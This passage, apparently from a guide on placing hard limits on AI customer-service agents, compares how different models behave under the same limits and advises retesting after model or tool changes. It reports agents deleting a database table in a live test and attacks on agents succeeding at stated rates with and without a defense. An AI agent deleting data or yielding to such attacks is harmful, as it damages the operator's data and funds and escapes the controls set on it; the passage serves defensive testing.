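A new model can behave very differently from the old one under the same limits. In Chen's live test, DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted the table less often than the two GPT models did on the same budget. Du and colleagues tried five models on simulated customer-service tasks. Depending on the model, 26% to 69% of attacks succeeded without a defense, compared with 4% to 16% with RATION. The models also ran in different agent software, which may explain part of the difference.

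A hard limit works the same way with any model, but a new model can change how often agents reach the limit, what they try next, how many approvals they request and how many tickets they finish. After a model change, the shop should rerun the ordinary-day and burst tests and go back to checking a larger sample of refunds for a few weeks.

A new refund tool, a new database field or an update to the proxy can break a working limit even if the model is the same. The shop can automate the tests at the exact limits, the inserted-deletion test and the missing-order-number test, and run them before every release.
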